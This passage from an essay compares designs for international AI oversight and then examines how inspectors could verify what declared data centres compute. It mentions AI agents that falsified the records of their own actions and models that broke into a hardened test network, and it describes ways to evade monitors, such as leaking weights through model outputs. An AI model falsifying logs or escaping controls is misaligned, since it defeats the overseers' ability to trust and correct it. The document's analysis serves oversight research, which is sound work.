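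The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, is the closest match. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, so no parliament had to ratify a treaty. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards. A commentary in Fortune (2026) also argues that finance is a better model than nuclear control, because AI, like banking, runs on commercial infrastructure that already spans the world.

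#### How a country lands on the grey list

FATF keeps a blacklist of the worst offenders and a longer grey list of countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses. A country usually reaches the grey list in four steps:

1. Assessors from other governments read its laws, then spend two or three weeks there interviewing regulators, prosecutors and banks.
2. FATF's members debate the assessors' report and grade the country on its laws and on how well they work.
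3. A country with enough bad grades gets about a year to improve.
4. If it makes too little progress, the members put it on the list, and its government commits to a plan with deadlines.

South Africa received a poor report in October 2021 and joined the grey list in February 2023 with 22 tasks to complete. It left in October 2025, after assessors visited to confirm that the reforms were in place.

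FATF tells its members to apply extra scrutiny to transactions with blacklisted countries. It doesn't demand the same for the grey list, but banks react anyway. A South African bank that wants to send dollars abroad usually needs an account with a bank that has access to the American payment system. That second bank earns a small fee on each payment, but a bad customer could cost it billions. HSBC agreed to pay US authorities about $1.9 billion in 2012 after Mexican drug cartels laundered money through it. Once a country is on the grey list, a bank can hardly claim it didn't know the risk, so it asks for more paperwork or closes the account. In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cuts the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of its GDP.

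#### A grey list for AI

Trager suggests that the AI standards could ban models that pose severe biological risks, require outside monitoring and safety tests, and keep any AI that builds its own successors under strict supervision. He thinks it would be easy to check whether countries had adopted the standards, since anyone can look up, for example, whether American law requires companies to report AI incidents.

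Checking whether the laws work would be harder. FATF has graded countries on this since 2013, because many had good laws that they barely used. To grade an AI regulator, assessors would need to know how many models it had tested, what it had found and whether it had ever stopped one. In the US, much of this information is classified or unpublished. Trager would fill part of the gap with data from the companies that supply computing power and information that leading developers agree to share directly.

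Suppose a country hosts a frontier developer but requires neither incident reports nor outside tests. It gets a bad report, fails to fix the problems within the year allowed, and goes on the list. The Netherlands could then refuse to sell it lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips. Germany could withhold precision optics, South Korea could withhold memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan could withhold chipmaking materials. Members could also stop buying AI services from companies whose supply chains run through the listed country.

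These penalties would probably work more slowly than the financial ones. Banks need to make payments every day, but a data centre full of chips keeps running for years after its suppliers stop delivering, so a listing would do more to prevent the next data centre than to restrain the existing one. Cloud companies would also have little reason to be as cautious as banks unless their own governments fined them for serving a careless developer, since dropping the customer would otherwise only lose them a sale. Anyone can also download published model weights without an export licence from a member.

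FATF's early history suggests that an AI body might also take longer to have an effect than to set up. FATF published its first standards within a year of being set up, but didn't begin naming uncooperative countries until 2000. It can revise its rules quickly in an emergency, as it did when it adopted new ones on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

#### When the worst performer is also the leading power

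The United States would probably fail the standards Trager describes if assessors applied them today. Several American states have binding rules, but federal testing is voluntary and the White House Accord has no penalties. Chatham House argues that Washington has no incentive to constrain its AI companies through international agreements when it could regulate them at home.

FATF has faced a milder version of this problem with the US, the leading financial power. In 2016 its assessors found that the US did too little to establish who really owned American companies, but the country did well enough on other measures to stay off the grey list. Congress passed an ownership disclosure law in January 2021, partly to meet the international standard, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

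A tougher FATF would not have solved this, because much of its power comes from the US. Banks around the world fear US fines and losing access to dollars, but neither threat works against Washington. In AI, the US depends more on other countries, since no American company can replace the Dutch lithography machines. Trager expects the US and China to join if their trading partners do. But those partners also depend on American chips, cloud services and models, and the order that took Fable 5 offline showed how quickly Washington can cut foreigners off. They might therefore be unwilling to put pressure on Washington.

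*Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (LaForge and Orr, 2026) suggests putting less of the pressure on Washington and more on AI companies. India, Japan, Brazil, the EU's members and others could admit companies to their combined markets only if they accepted independent audits and testing before release. An American developer could then qualify even if the US government did not join. This is the more promising route while the US stays outside, but it would work only on companies that want to sell to those markets, and it would miss models that a developer keeps for its own use.

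China has a different objection to international checks. Chatham House says China cannot accept outsiders' access to confidential model weights and training processes. Certification would not require that access, but assessors would have little independent evidence of how strictly Chinese officials applied their own rules. A government could also pass every test while running a secret military project. FATF has a similar weakness, since it relies on governments to police banks and has no good way to respond when the government is the offender.

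### Bodies that study AI and record its failures

The United Nations now has bodies devoted to AI, but none of them can make a developer do anything. The most scientific is a panel of 40 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its members serve as individuals, not on behalf of governments or companies. They were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

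The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. It also says that governments need evidence to act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It cites estimates that the US has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 percent, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports that many poorer countries depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

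The panel offers a health ministry in Zambia an assessment of the evidence by people who don't work for the company announcing a cure or for the US government. But the panel cannot require a developer to hand over data. If it wanted to assess how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, it would face the same redactions as METR's other readers.

Governments discussed the report at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, where every country had an equal seat. It ended with a call for an inclusive and beneficial system of governance, as Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports. The dialogue can put a subject on the agenda, but it can't demand a document or a test from a company. More than 1,500 written submissions beforehand showed one reason why agreement is difficult. Governments were the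 only group to put building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, said that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

China has meanwhile proposed its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). They include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists broad aims, such as making AI safe, fair and beneficial, but mentions no right to test models or inspect companies. China hosts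 several leading developers, so the organisation could become important if Beijing ever let it examine them.

#### The places where AI is built

Accascina, a former UN Development Programme official, thinks the UN focuses on the wrong side of the AI industry. It works on what he calls the demand side, meaning how countries receive AI, use it and cope with its effects. It has almost no presence on the supply side, where companies train, test and release models. No multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. He asks why the other 191 states should not get the same safety assurance that British and American testers get.

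He proposes a modest remedy in which the UN would assemble a small evaluation unit from existing resources, such as its International Computing Centre, and invite developers to extend their voluntary agreements with AISI and CAISI to the new unit. He argues that developers would gain a credential recognized outside the UK and the US, and might avoid negotiating with one country after another.

He is right about the gap, but his unit would enter laboratories by invitation, as METR does, and would also need Washington to tolerate it. Even AISI had to wait for some new models in September, and a UN unit with staff from many countries would probably wait longer. It might still be useful if it could test models after release and publish the results, because governments without their own institute would no longer have to rely on the developer's account.

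#### An incident registry

In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked for a body that would deal with developers more directly. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they want it to set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks, and to keep a registry of serious security incidents. Developers would at first keep such models on computers not connected to outside networks. The news site Arab48, which counted 406 signatures, says developers would have to report containment failures to the new body, which would later make the failures public. Governments would have to write that duty into law, because the letter cannot impose it.

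The scientists distinguish containment, which limits what a model can reach if it misbehaves, from alignment. Toby Walsh, one of the signatories, told Australia's ABC that basic precautions, such as isolating the test environment and giving the systems fewer permissions, could have prevented some recent breaches. He compares the registry to the study of air accidents, which lets the whole industry learn from each crash.

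Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not existential risks. That is a serious objection to the signatories' wider fears but a weak one to a registry, since accident reports are best at preventing engineering failures. The letter itself calls some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*.

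A registry has a different weakness because companies can report only the failures they notice. Trager writes that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack found a way to falsify the records of their actions. Companies may also withhold reports that could lead to a fine. Aviation deals with this by separating accident investigation from blame. An AI registry would probably need a similar rule, which would make it less useful for punishing careless developers.

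### A treaty that forbids development above set limits

Standards and registries are based on the assumption that developers can make advanced AI safe enough if they take care. People who doubt this want governments to stop the most dangerous work. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that in September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for enforceable international "red lines" by the end of 2026. They did not specify the lines, and less than a month before that deadline, governments have not agreed on any.

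Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, did specify them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit whose leaders believe that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards it, potentially for decades, while people went on using existing AI. It counts hardware in equivalents of the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022:

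| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Report the code and data in advance; use only approved methods; get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
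| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

The upper limit is low, at about a third of the operations the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025. The limit on chips is also low, at about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025 prices. A cheat with one permitted cluster of sixteen H100s, running at full rated speed, would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A cheat who secretly linked 24 such clusters could reach 10²⁴ in a month, if the links were fast enough. Governments would therefore have 120 days to find the larger groups of chips on their territory and move them into declared facilities. They would update their lists every 90 days and give two weeks' notice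 before moving any chips.

#### Why the draft also restricts research

The draft's limits would weaken as training methods improved, as would an inspectorate's threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that reaching a given level of ability takes a third as many operations each year. After five years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 4 × 10²¹, and anyone could train it without approval.

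The draft therefore restricts research into better general-purpose training methods, training spread across many sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Where it prohibits work outright, it also bans funding, teaching and publishing that work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the limits meaningful.

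Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models could not obviously do much to advance AI research, so inspectors could focus on training and let people run those models fairly freely. But METR has since attributed most of the speed-up it measured at Anthropic to AI doing AI research. A treaty signed now would therefore have to control what people ask existing models to do. Scher and colleagues warned that this would need more invasive monitoring and might be impossible.

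#### Who would be in charge

The United States and China would form the first Executive Council, and either could veto its decisions. Other countries would join to get promised access to chips or to avoid sanctions. The council could amend the treaty for all members without a vote by the others.

The council would also have to agree unanimously before inspectors could visit a suspicious site at short notice. The US and China, the two countries most able to break the rules, could therefore each block the strongest form of inspection on their own territory. Scher and colleagues expect each country to rely on its own intelligence agencies as well, and the draft gives both governments all the information the treaty's technical staff collect.

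Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage another country's computers or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or destroy its large groups of chips.

Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* objects that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This comparison may understate the difficulty facing the draft treaty. The world has survived several failures of the nuclear treaty, but Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence anywhere could be fatal, so their treaty would have to work without a single failure.

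They accept that governments are not ready for any of this and sketch six stages:

1. The US and China declare shared principles, including a promise not to strike first with AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. They open secure lines of communication and notify each other of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to monitor chips.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on alignment, unemployment and the concentration of power.
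6. Once they have solutions, the world builds superintelligence under supervision.

The early stages would be worth having even if the later ones never came. For example, two rivals that notify each other of large training runs are less likely to panic over a rumour.

#### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the main drawbacks of their proposal. The world would lose some benefits of AI, and the US would give up its lead. Inspections might expose secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and governments would gain powers they could abuse.

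The loss of benefits is the easiest to picture. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* asks whether a committee would tell a man with advanced cancer that his treatment broke the agreed pace. Under the draft, the hypothetical tuberculosis company could keep running the model that designed its cure and could apply to train a specialised medical model, even one above the limit, but it could not train a more capable general model. Some later cures might therefore arrive years late or never, and nobody would know which cures had been affected.

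Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (October 2026) proposes an alternative that would try to keep more of the benefits. It would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models but allow chips designed only to run approved ones. As older chips wore out or were retired, large-scale training would become impractical, and officials would have less need to watch what each data centre was doing. People could still use the approved models widely, but these would be limited to the models available when the pause began.

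Whether a halt is worth the loss depends mostly on how likely disaster is without one. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt, and few people who accept that figure would disagree. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand, or who thinks researchers need stronger models to learn how to control them, would think a halt gives up decades of medical progress for very little.

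The draft could also entrench the power of the states that run it. It would let officials track researchers and gather chips under government supervision, with Washington and Beijing at the top. Lee, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, warns in *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI* that barriers raised before latecomers catch up naturally favour those already ahead. Zambia, for example, would have to declare a computer cluster costing half a million dollars under rules it had no vote on.

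Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous for freedom than a halt. They argue that if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give countries time to build institutions that could restrain such owners. To limit abuse by officials, Scher and colleagues would define their powers narrowly, require transparency and make several countries share control.

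This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon and sees no milder way to prevent its misuse. It is less convincing about how the halt would end. The US and China would both have to agree to lift the restrictions, and either might prefer to keep a system that held its rivals back. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions, such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems, but the two governments would decide whether researchers had met them.

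### The designs side by side

| Design | Membership | Access to developers | Sanctions | Speed | What outsiders must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and dialogue | 40 independent experts; all UN member states | None | None | Already at work; next report due for May 2027 | What developers choose to publish |
| China's cooperation organisation | 29 founding countries | None announced | None announced | Founding agreement signed in July 2026 | Members' own governments |
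| Containment and incident body | Not settled | Compulsory incident reports, if governments require them | None of its own | No founding date | Developers to notice failures and report them |
| Certification body | Governments that adopt its standards | Indirect, through national regulators and computing suppliers | Public listing and loss of AI trade | Months to set up; probably years to have much effect | National regulators, especially in the leading countries |
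| Inspectorate like the IAEA | Most countries | Visits to declared sites, and to some others | Referral to governments and the Security Council | Probably years | Powerful states to act on the findings |
| Treaty ban | US and China first, then as many others as possible | Constant monitoring of chips; review of code and data; interviews with researchers | Sanctions, sabotage and military force | 120 days to gather chips once in force, but no political support yet | The US and China not to shield their own violations |

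## Whether a declared data centre can be checked without exposing its secrets

To find out what a data centre has been computing, international inspectors would need evidence from a model's weights, training data and code, the things the owner most wants to protect. The code could help a rival build a better model, and the records of a working service contain many of its customers' private questions. An inspector who read all this would know enough to repeat the work.

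Researchers have therefore looked for ways to test secrets without reading them. Suppose the tuberculosis company declares that it spent 90 days training one medical model in a data centre with 100,000 chips, and that a treaty requires every such model to pass a test for dangerous biological knowledge. Baker and colleagues break the inspectors' job at a declared site into three questions:

- Did the company produce this model in the way it declared?
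- Does the model meet the rule, in this case by passing the test?
- Did the chips do any other large job that the company left out?

A company that wanted to cheat would exploit whatever the inspectors were worst at checking. For example, even a very good test of the model wouldn't help if they couldn't tell what a quarter of the chips were doing.

### A room that lets almost nothing out

Most of the proposals depend on a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that the inspectors and the company both guard. The inspectors supply the chips and keep the company from tampering with them, so they can trust the results. The company controls what leaves the room, and can block radio signals, cut outside connections and search people for storage devices on their way out. It then brings in its model weights, data and code, the inspectors' software tests them, and only the result comes out.

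A result of "pass" or "fail" is one bit of information, while a one-terabyte model contains about eight trillion bits, so the company could allow thousands of such results without giving much away. But a bare "fail" doesn't help inspectors work out what went wrong. Human auditors could look at partial results and design new tests, but they would remember some of what they saw. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might do this work inside the room and then have their memories erased. Rival governments would still have to agree on an AI system that neither could have rigged.

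Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". A trusted cluster may need the same kind of chip the company uses, and at least one side will probably distrust the chip's maker. But inspecting and guarding a thousand chips is a much smaller job than doing the same for millions.

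### Three ways to watch the chips

A trusted cluster can test only the files the company brings to it. To find out whether those files match what happened in the data centre, inspectors need evidence from the machines. Baker and colleagues describe three technical sources, which inspectors could use together and supplement with whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence:

| Source | What it records | Who must trust it | What remains to be built |
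|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | The code and data the chips used | Inspectors must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and be sure the owner has not altered it | Features that can withstand a government with physical access; software that recognises disguised work |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips or servers, or in and out of the building | Both sides must vet the device or be able to watch it work | Taps for the fastest links; a way to prove from the traffic that only declared work ran |
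| Sensors such as power meters | Electrical current, temperature and similar signals | Inspectors must trust the sensor, and the owner must be sure it isn't a spying device | Reliable ways to turn a signal into an amount or kind of computing; tamper-evident casings |

#### Features inside the chips

Many AI chips already have secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and Confidential Computing, which lets it run an agreed program on data that even the computer's owner cannot read. Together, these features could produce a signed certificate that lists the code and data behind a particular model.

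Companies already sell simpler versions of this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs language models in protected hardware under a public policy listing the approved versions. Britain's AISI has also piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

These services protect customers from a cloud company that might try to look at their data. A treaty would need the same features to withstand a government that controls the building, may also control the chip's manufacturer, and can spend years looking for a flaw. The record of these features is discouraging. Baker and colleagues recount that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. In 2024 alone, researchers found 55 flaws in Intel's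 and AMD's protected-computing technologies. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on checking AI training, calls trusted hardware an "important but incomplete trust boundary".

Manufacturers often cannot repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Another difficulty is that frontier training uses thousands of chips at once. Ansari (2026) reported in April, in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, that Confidential Computing did not yet cover jobs spread across several AI chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

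Chips also contain counters that track how much work they do. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) shows how a company can use them to estimate what share of its chips' capacity it is using, without changing any software. An inspector would have less reason to trust the counters, because manufacturers designed them for finding faults and the owner may be able to alter the readings.

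#### Network taps

A tap copies some of the data that machines exchange, so inspectors can compare it with what the declared job should have produced. The closer a tap is to the chips, the more it can capture, but the harder it is to install. The fastest links use proprietary technology, sometimes inside the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign them to allow tapping. Taps between servers are easier to fit but miss what happens inside each server. The traffic between servers could still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so inspectors could keep only a sample. They would then have to prove from that sample that the machines ran only the declared program, a problem that Baker and colleagues also describe as unsolved.

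*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "secure gateway" with a narrower task. It would sit where the data centre connects to the outside world, compute fingerprints of all data entering or leaving, and send inspectors only those fingerprints. The inspectors could later pick any fingerprint and require the company to bring the matching data to a trusted cluster.

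The design does not require either side to trust the other's processors. Glass splitters divide the light in the optical fibres, so the company can confirm that the inspectors receive only fingerprints, and the inspectors can confirm that the company has not altered them. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side commits to a secret number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

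The gateway would make it harder to get the results of a secret job out of the data centre, but it would not stop a company from running one. The largest remaining leak is in the model's answers, where small variations could carry hidden data at about 0.1 bits per token (a token is a word or part of one). In the worst case, every chip is running at full capacity and the cheat controls every answer. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes a model's answers exactly repeatable could close most of the leak. The Chinese company DeepSeek published some in April 2026 that reportedly causes little loss of speed.

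Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They point to existing equipment that does similar work at full speed, and expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design also depends on guards and inspections to ensure that data has no other way out of the building.

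#### Power meters and other sensors

An external sensor lets inspectors check a chip's work without trusting the chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded for 23.4 hours. A program learned the electrical pattern of the permitted work (answering queries and sitting idle) and flagged anything that looked different. Kimpson also ran forbidden training, some of it disguised in five ways. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained training. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

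This is a strong result, but it comes from one chip running a small model. At the same false alarm rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for many chips raising the alarm together. The permitted work also included no training. At the tuberculosis company's data centre, where training is the declared activity, inspectors would have to tell one training run from another, which the experiment did not test.

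The method also needs an honest recording of the permitted work. If the company runs some training while the inspectors make that recording, the program may later miss hidden training and give no sign of it. Inspectors can test the program on work they know to be training, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every failure of this kind. Two other 2026 studies that Kimpson describes taught programs to recognise training directly. The programs were 97 and 98 percent accurate in ordinary tests, but one program's detection rate fell to 43 percent against a disguise that was new to it.

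### Repeating a random part of the work

Inspectors can check a company's account of its training without repeating all of it. The company saves a snapshot of the weights at regular intervals and keeps the code and data it used between one snapshot and the next. The check has five steps:

1. During training, the company runs each snapshot and its records through a hash function and gives the inspectors only the short fingerprints.
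2. After training, the inspectors choose some segments at random. A segment is the work between two neighbouring snapshots.
3. The company brings the records for those segments to the trusted cluster, which recomputes the fingerprints to confirm that nothing has changed.
4. The cluster loads the earlier snapshot and repeats the training in that segment.
5. It compares the result with the company's next snapshot and reports only whether the two agree.

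The company hands over the fingerprints first, so it cannot rewrite its records after learning which ones the inspectors want. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar system for customers who pay another company to adapt or run a model. The customer receives fingerprints of the intermediate results, picks any part of the work, and has protected hardware repeat it.

A cryptographic proof that the whole computation was correct would be better still, because nobody would have to repeat the work. But Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, note that existing methods can take hundreds of seconds to prove a single answer from a model with billions of weights. Their own method saves time by checking a few randomly chosen steps, so it also relies on a sample.

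#### How many segments to check

Suppose a share *f* of the segments is false and the inspectors check *n* of them. Each random pick has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on an honest segment, so the chance of catching at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the segments are false and the inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they check at least one false segment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The total number of segments hardly affects this chance as long as it is much larger than 300.

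The number of segments affects how much computing the checks require. If the company divided a run of 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations into 10,000 segments, checking 300 of them would mean repeating 3 percent of the work. A trusted cluster of 1,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about seven months. With 100,000 shorter segments, 300 checks would take about three weeks, but the company would have to store ten times as many snapshots.

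The 95 percent figure depends heavily on how much of the record is false and how reliable each check is:

| Situation | Chance that 300 checks catch it |
|---|---|
| 1% of segments false, and every check on a false segment exposes it | 95% |
| 1% false, but a check exposes a false segment only half the time | 78% |
| 0.1% false, with reliable checks | 26% |
| 0.01% false, with reliable checks | 3% |

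If a smaller share of segments is false, inspectors can compensate by checking more segments. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent are false, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. But some lies need only a few false segments. For example, if a company joined the records of two different training runs, only the segment at the join might fail the check. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running quick tests on every segment as well as repeating a few in full.

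The formula also assumes that the company cannot invent records that would pass a repeat of the training. Researchers have proposed several defences, such as requiring the company to train on the data in a random order it did not choose, or checking each snapshot of the model for signs that it had just been trained on the right data. Nobody yet knows which combination would be enough, so this is a more serious gap than the size of the sample.

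#### When honest results do not match

Honest companies can fail the check too. Computers round numbers as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and AI chips often change the order to save time. If 1 percent of honest segments failed to match for this reason, 300 checks would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one false accusation. Inspectors could accept small differences, but a dishonest company could then hide small changes among them.

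Baker and colleagues think repeating a model's answers exactly is feasible if the company records the random choices, keeps queries in the same groups and uses whole-number arithmetic. Training is harder to repeat exactly. Although Google trained its first Gemini models on computers that gave repeatable results, *OVIG* finds exact repetition difficult to combine with the shortcuts that make training fast.

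Checking a model's answers raises another privacy problem, because inspectors can repeat only the queries that the company has stored. Those queries may contain medical records or government secrets, and some developers let customers forbid storage. Baker and colleagues suggest storing queries only briefly, letting large customers keep their own records, and exempting small customers. Storage would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of running the model.

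### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

A company could hand over accurate records but leave out a whole computing job. To look for missing jobs, inspectors can compare the work the chips probably did with the work the company declared, much as nuclear inspectors compare a plant's stock with its accounts.

The tuberculosis company has 100,000 chips, each with a rated peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose they average 40 percent of that peak for 90 days, which is 7.776 million seconds:

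100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

If the company declared 2.5 × 10²⁶, about 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations remain unexplained. That is roughly twenty times what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so the inspectors would certainly want to know where they went. But the gap depends on the 40 percent figure, and each five-point error in it changes the total by about 0.4 × 10²⁶:

| Average use of rated peak | Estimated total (operations) | Unexplained |
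|---|---|---|
| 32% | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | About zero |
| 35% | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 0.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 45% | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak computing speed that goes into the calculations a model requires. Around 50 percent is common in well-run training, but MFU can range from below 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the job and the hardware. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains that chips lose time waiting for memory, for other chips and for their next instructions. The standard "GPU utilization" reading doesn't help much because it measures how much of the time a chip is active, not how much computation it does. Chips also repeat some calculations to avoid storing the results, which uses power but may not appear in the declared total.

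If the inspectors assumed 50 percent to be safe, an honest company that had managed only 32 percent would seem to have hidden more than a third of its work. If they assumed 32 percent, a company that had achieved 40 percent could hide an enormous training run. They could narrow the range by running the declared job on similar chips, measuring its speed, and comparing its pattern of power use with the data centre's. Precise readings might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors worldwide.

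How much an error of 0.4 × 10²⁶ operations matters depends on the limit a treaty sets. The error might be tolerable if a treaty required inspection only above 10²⁶ operations. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban most new training above 10²⁴, and the error is nearly forty times that limit. Inspectors could not enforce such a ban at a site this size with this kind of account alone.

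#### What inspectors could do about a gap

The inspectors could ask the company to explain, look more closely at particular machines, or require it to pause some of them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that these options make monitored sites the more manageable part of enforcing a treaty. If the checks leave too much doubt, inspectors can have the chips switched off and confirm that they stay off, which is far easier than proving what a running chip is doing. But shutdowns are expensive for the owner, and few governments would accept a rule that required one for every unexplained gap.

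Scher and Thiergart propose a less drastic physical limit for data centres that are meant only to answer queries. Chips could be wired in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the rest of the building. The groups could still send out text, but couldn't easily exchange the much larger amounts of data that a big training run needs. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. This protection may not last. Ansari cites research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips.

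### How ready the tools are

Ansari rates 20 hardware tools by how soon governments could use them. Physical inspection, cloud companies' billing records and basic power monitoring are available now. On-chip counting of operations, proof of how a company trained a model, and certificates strong enough for a treaty still require research, though a treaty between rivals would need these tools most.

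Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip tools would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. If the work started now, they would be in place between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. External devices could arrive sooner because companies could add them to existing chips. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of a tamper-resistant monitoring unit in less than two years. In April 2026, Ansari still listed it among ideas without a working prototype.

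A lack of funding is a major reason for the slow progress. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for such units in 2024, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for related devices in 2025. By comparison, the chips in the tuberculosis company's data centre would cost $3 billion at the H100 price they use.

Progress in AI could speed up the work by helping to prove that security software has no flaws, but the same AI systems will help attackers. OpenAI's Astra models broke into AISI's hardened test network without human help, and a government trying to defeat an inspection device could use models at least as capable.

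Ansari argues that the devices don't need to be impossible to break. A major government could tamper with one chip in a well-equipped laboratory, but tampering with thousands without leaving traces is much harder. As with the IAEA's seals, it may be enough for inspectors to discover afterwards that someone has interfered. This is a sensible standard for machines the inspectors can visit, but it doesn't protect against a flaw that the manufacturer builds into every chip.

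For now, inspectors could count the chips at a declared site, measure their power use and confirm that some are switched off. They could not reliably tell what a large running data centre was computing if its government was determined to deceive them. But a company that wants to prove its honesty could start giving an outside body fingerprints of its training records today, at little cost and without revealing anything useful. Inspectors could check those records years later with better tools, but only if the company had supplied the fingerprints at the time of training.

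### What a perfect check would miss

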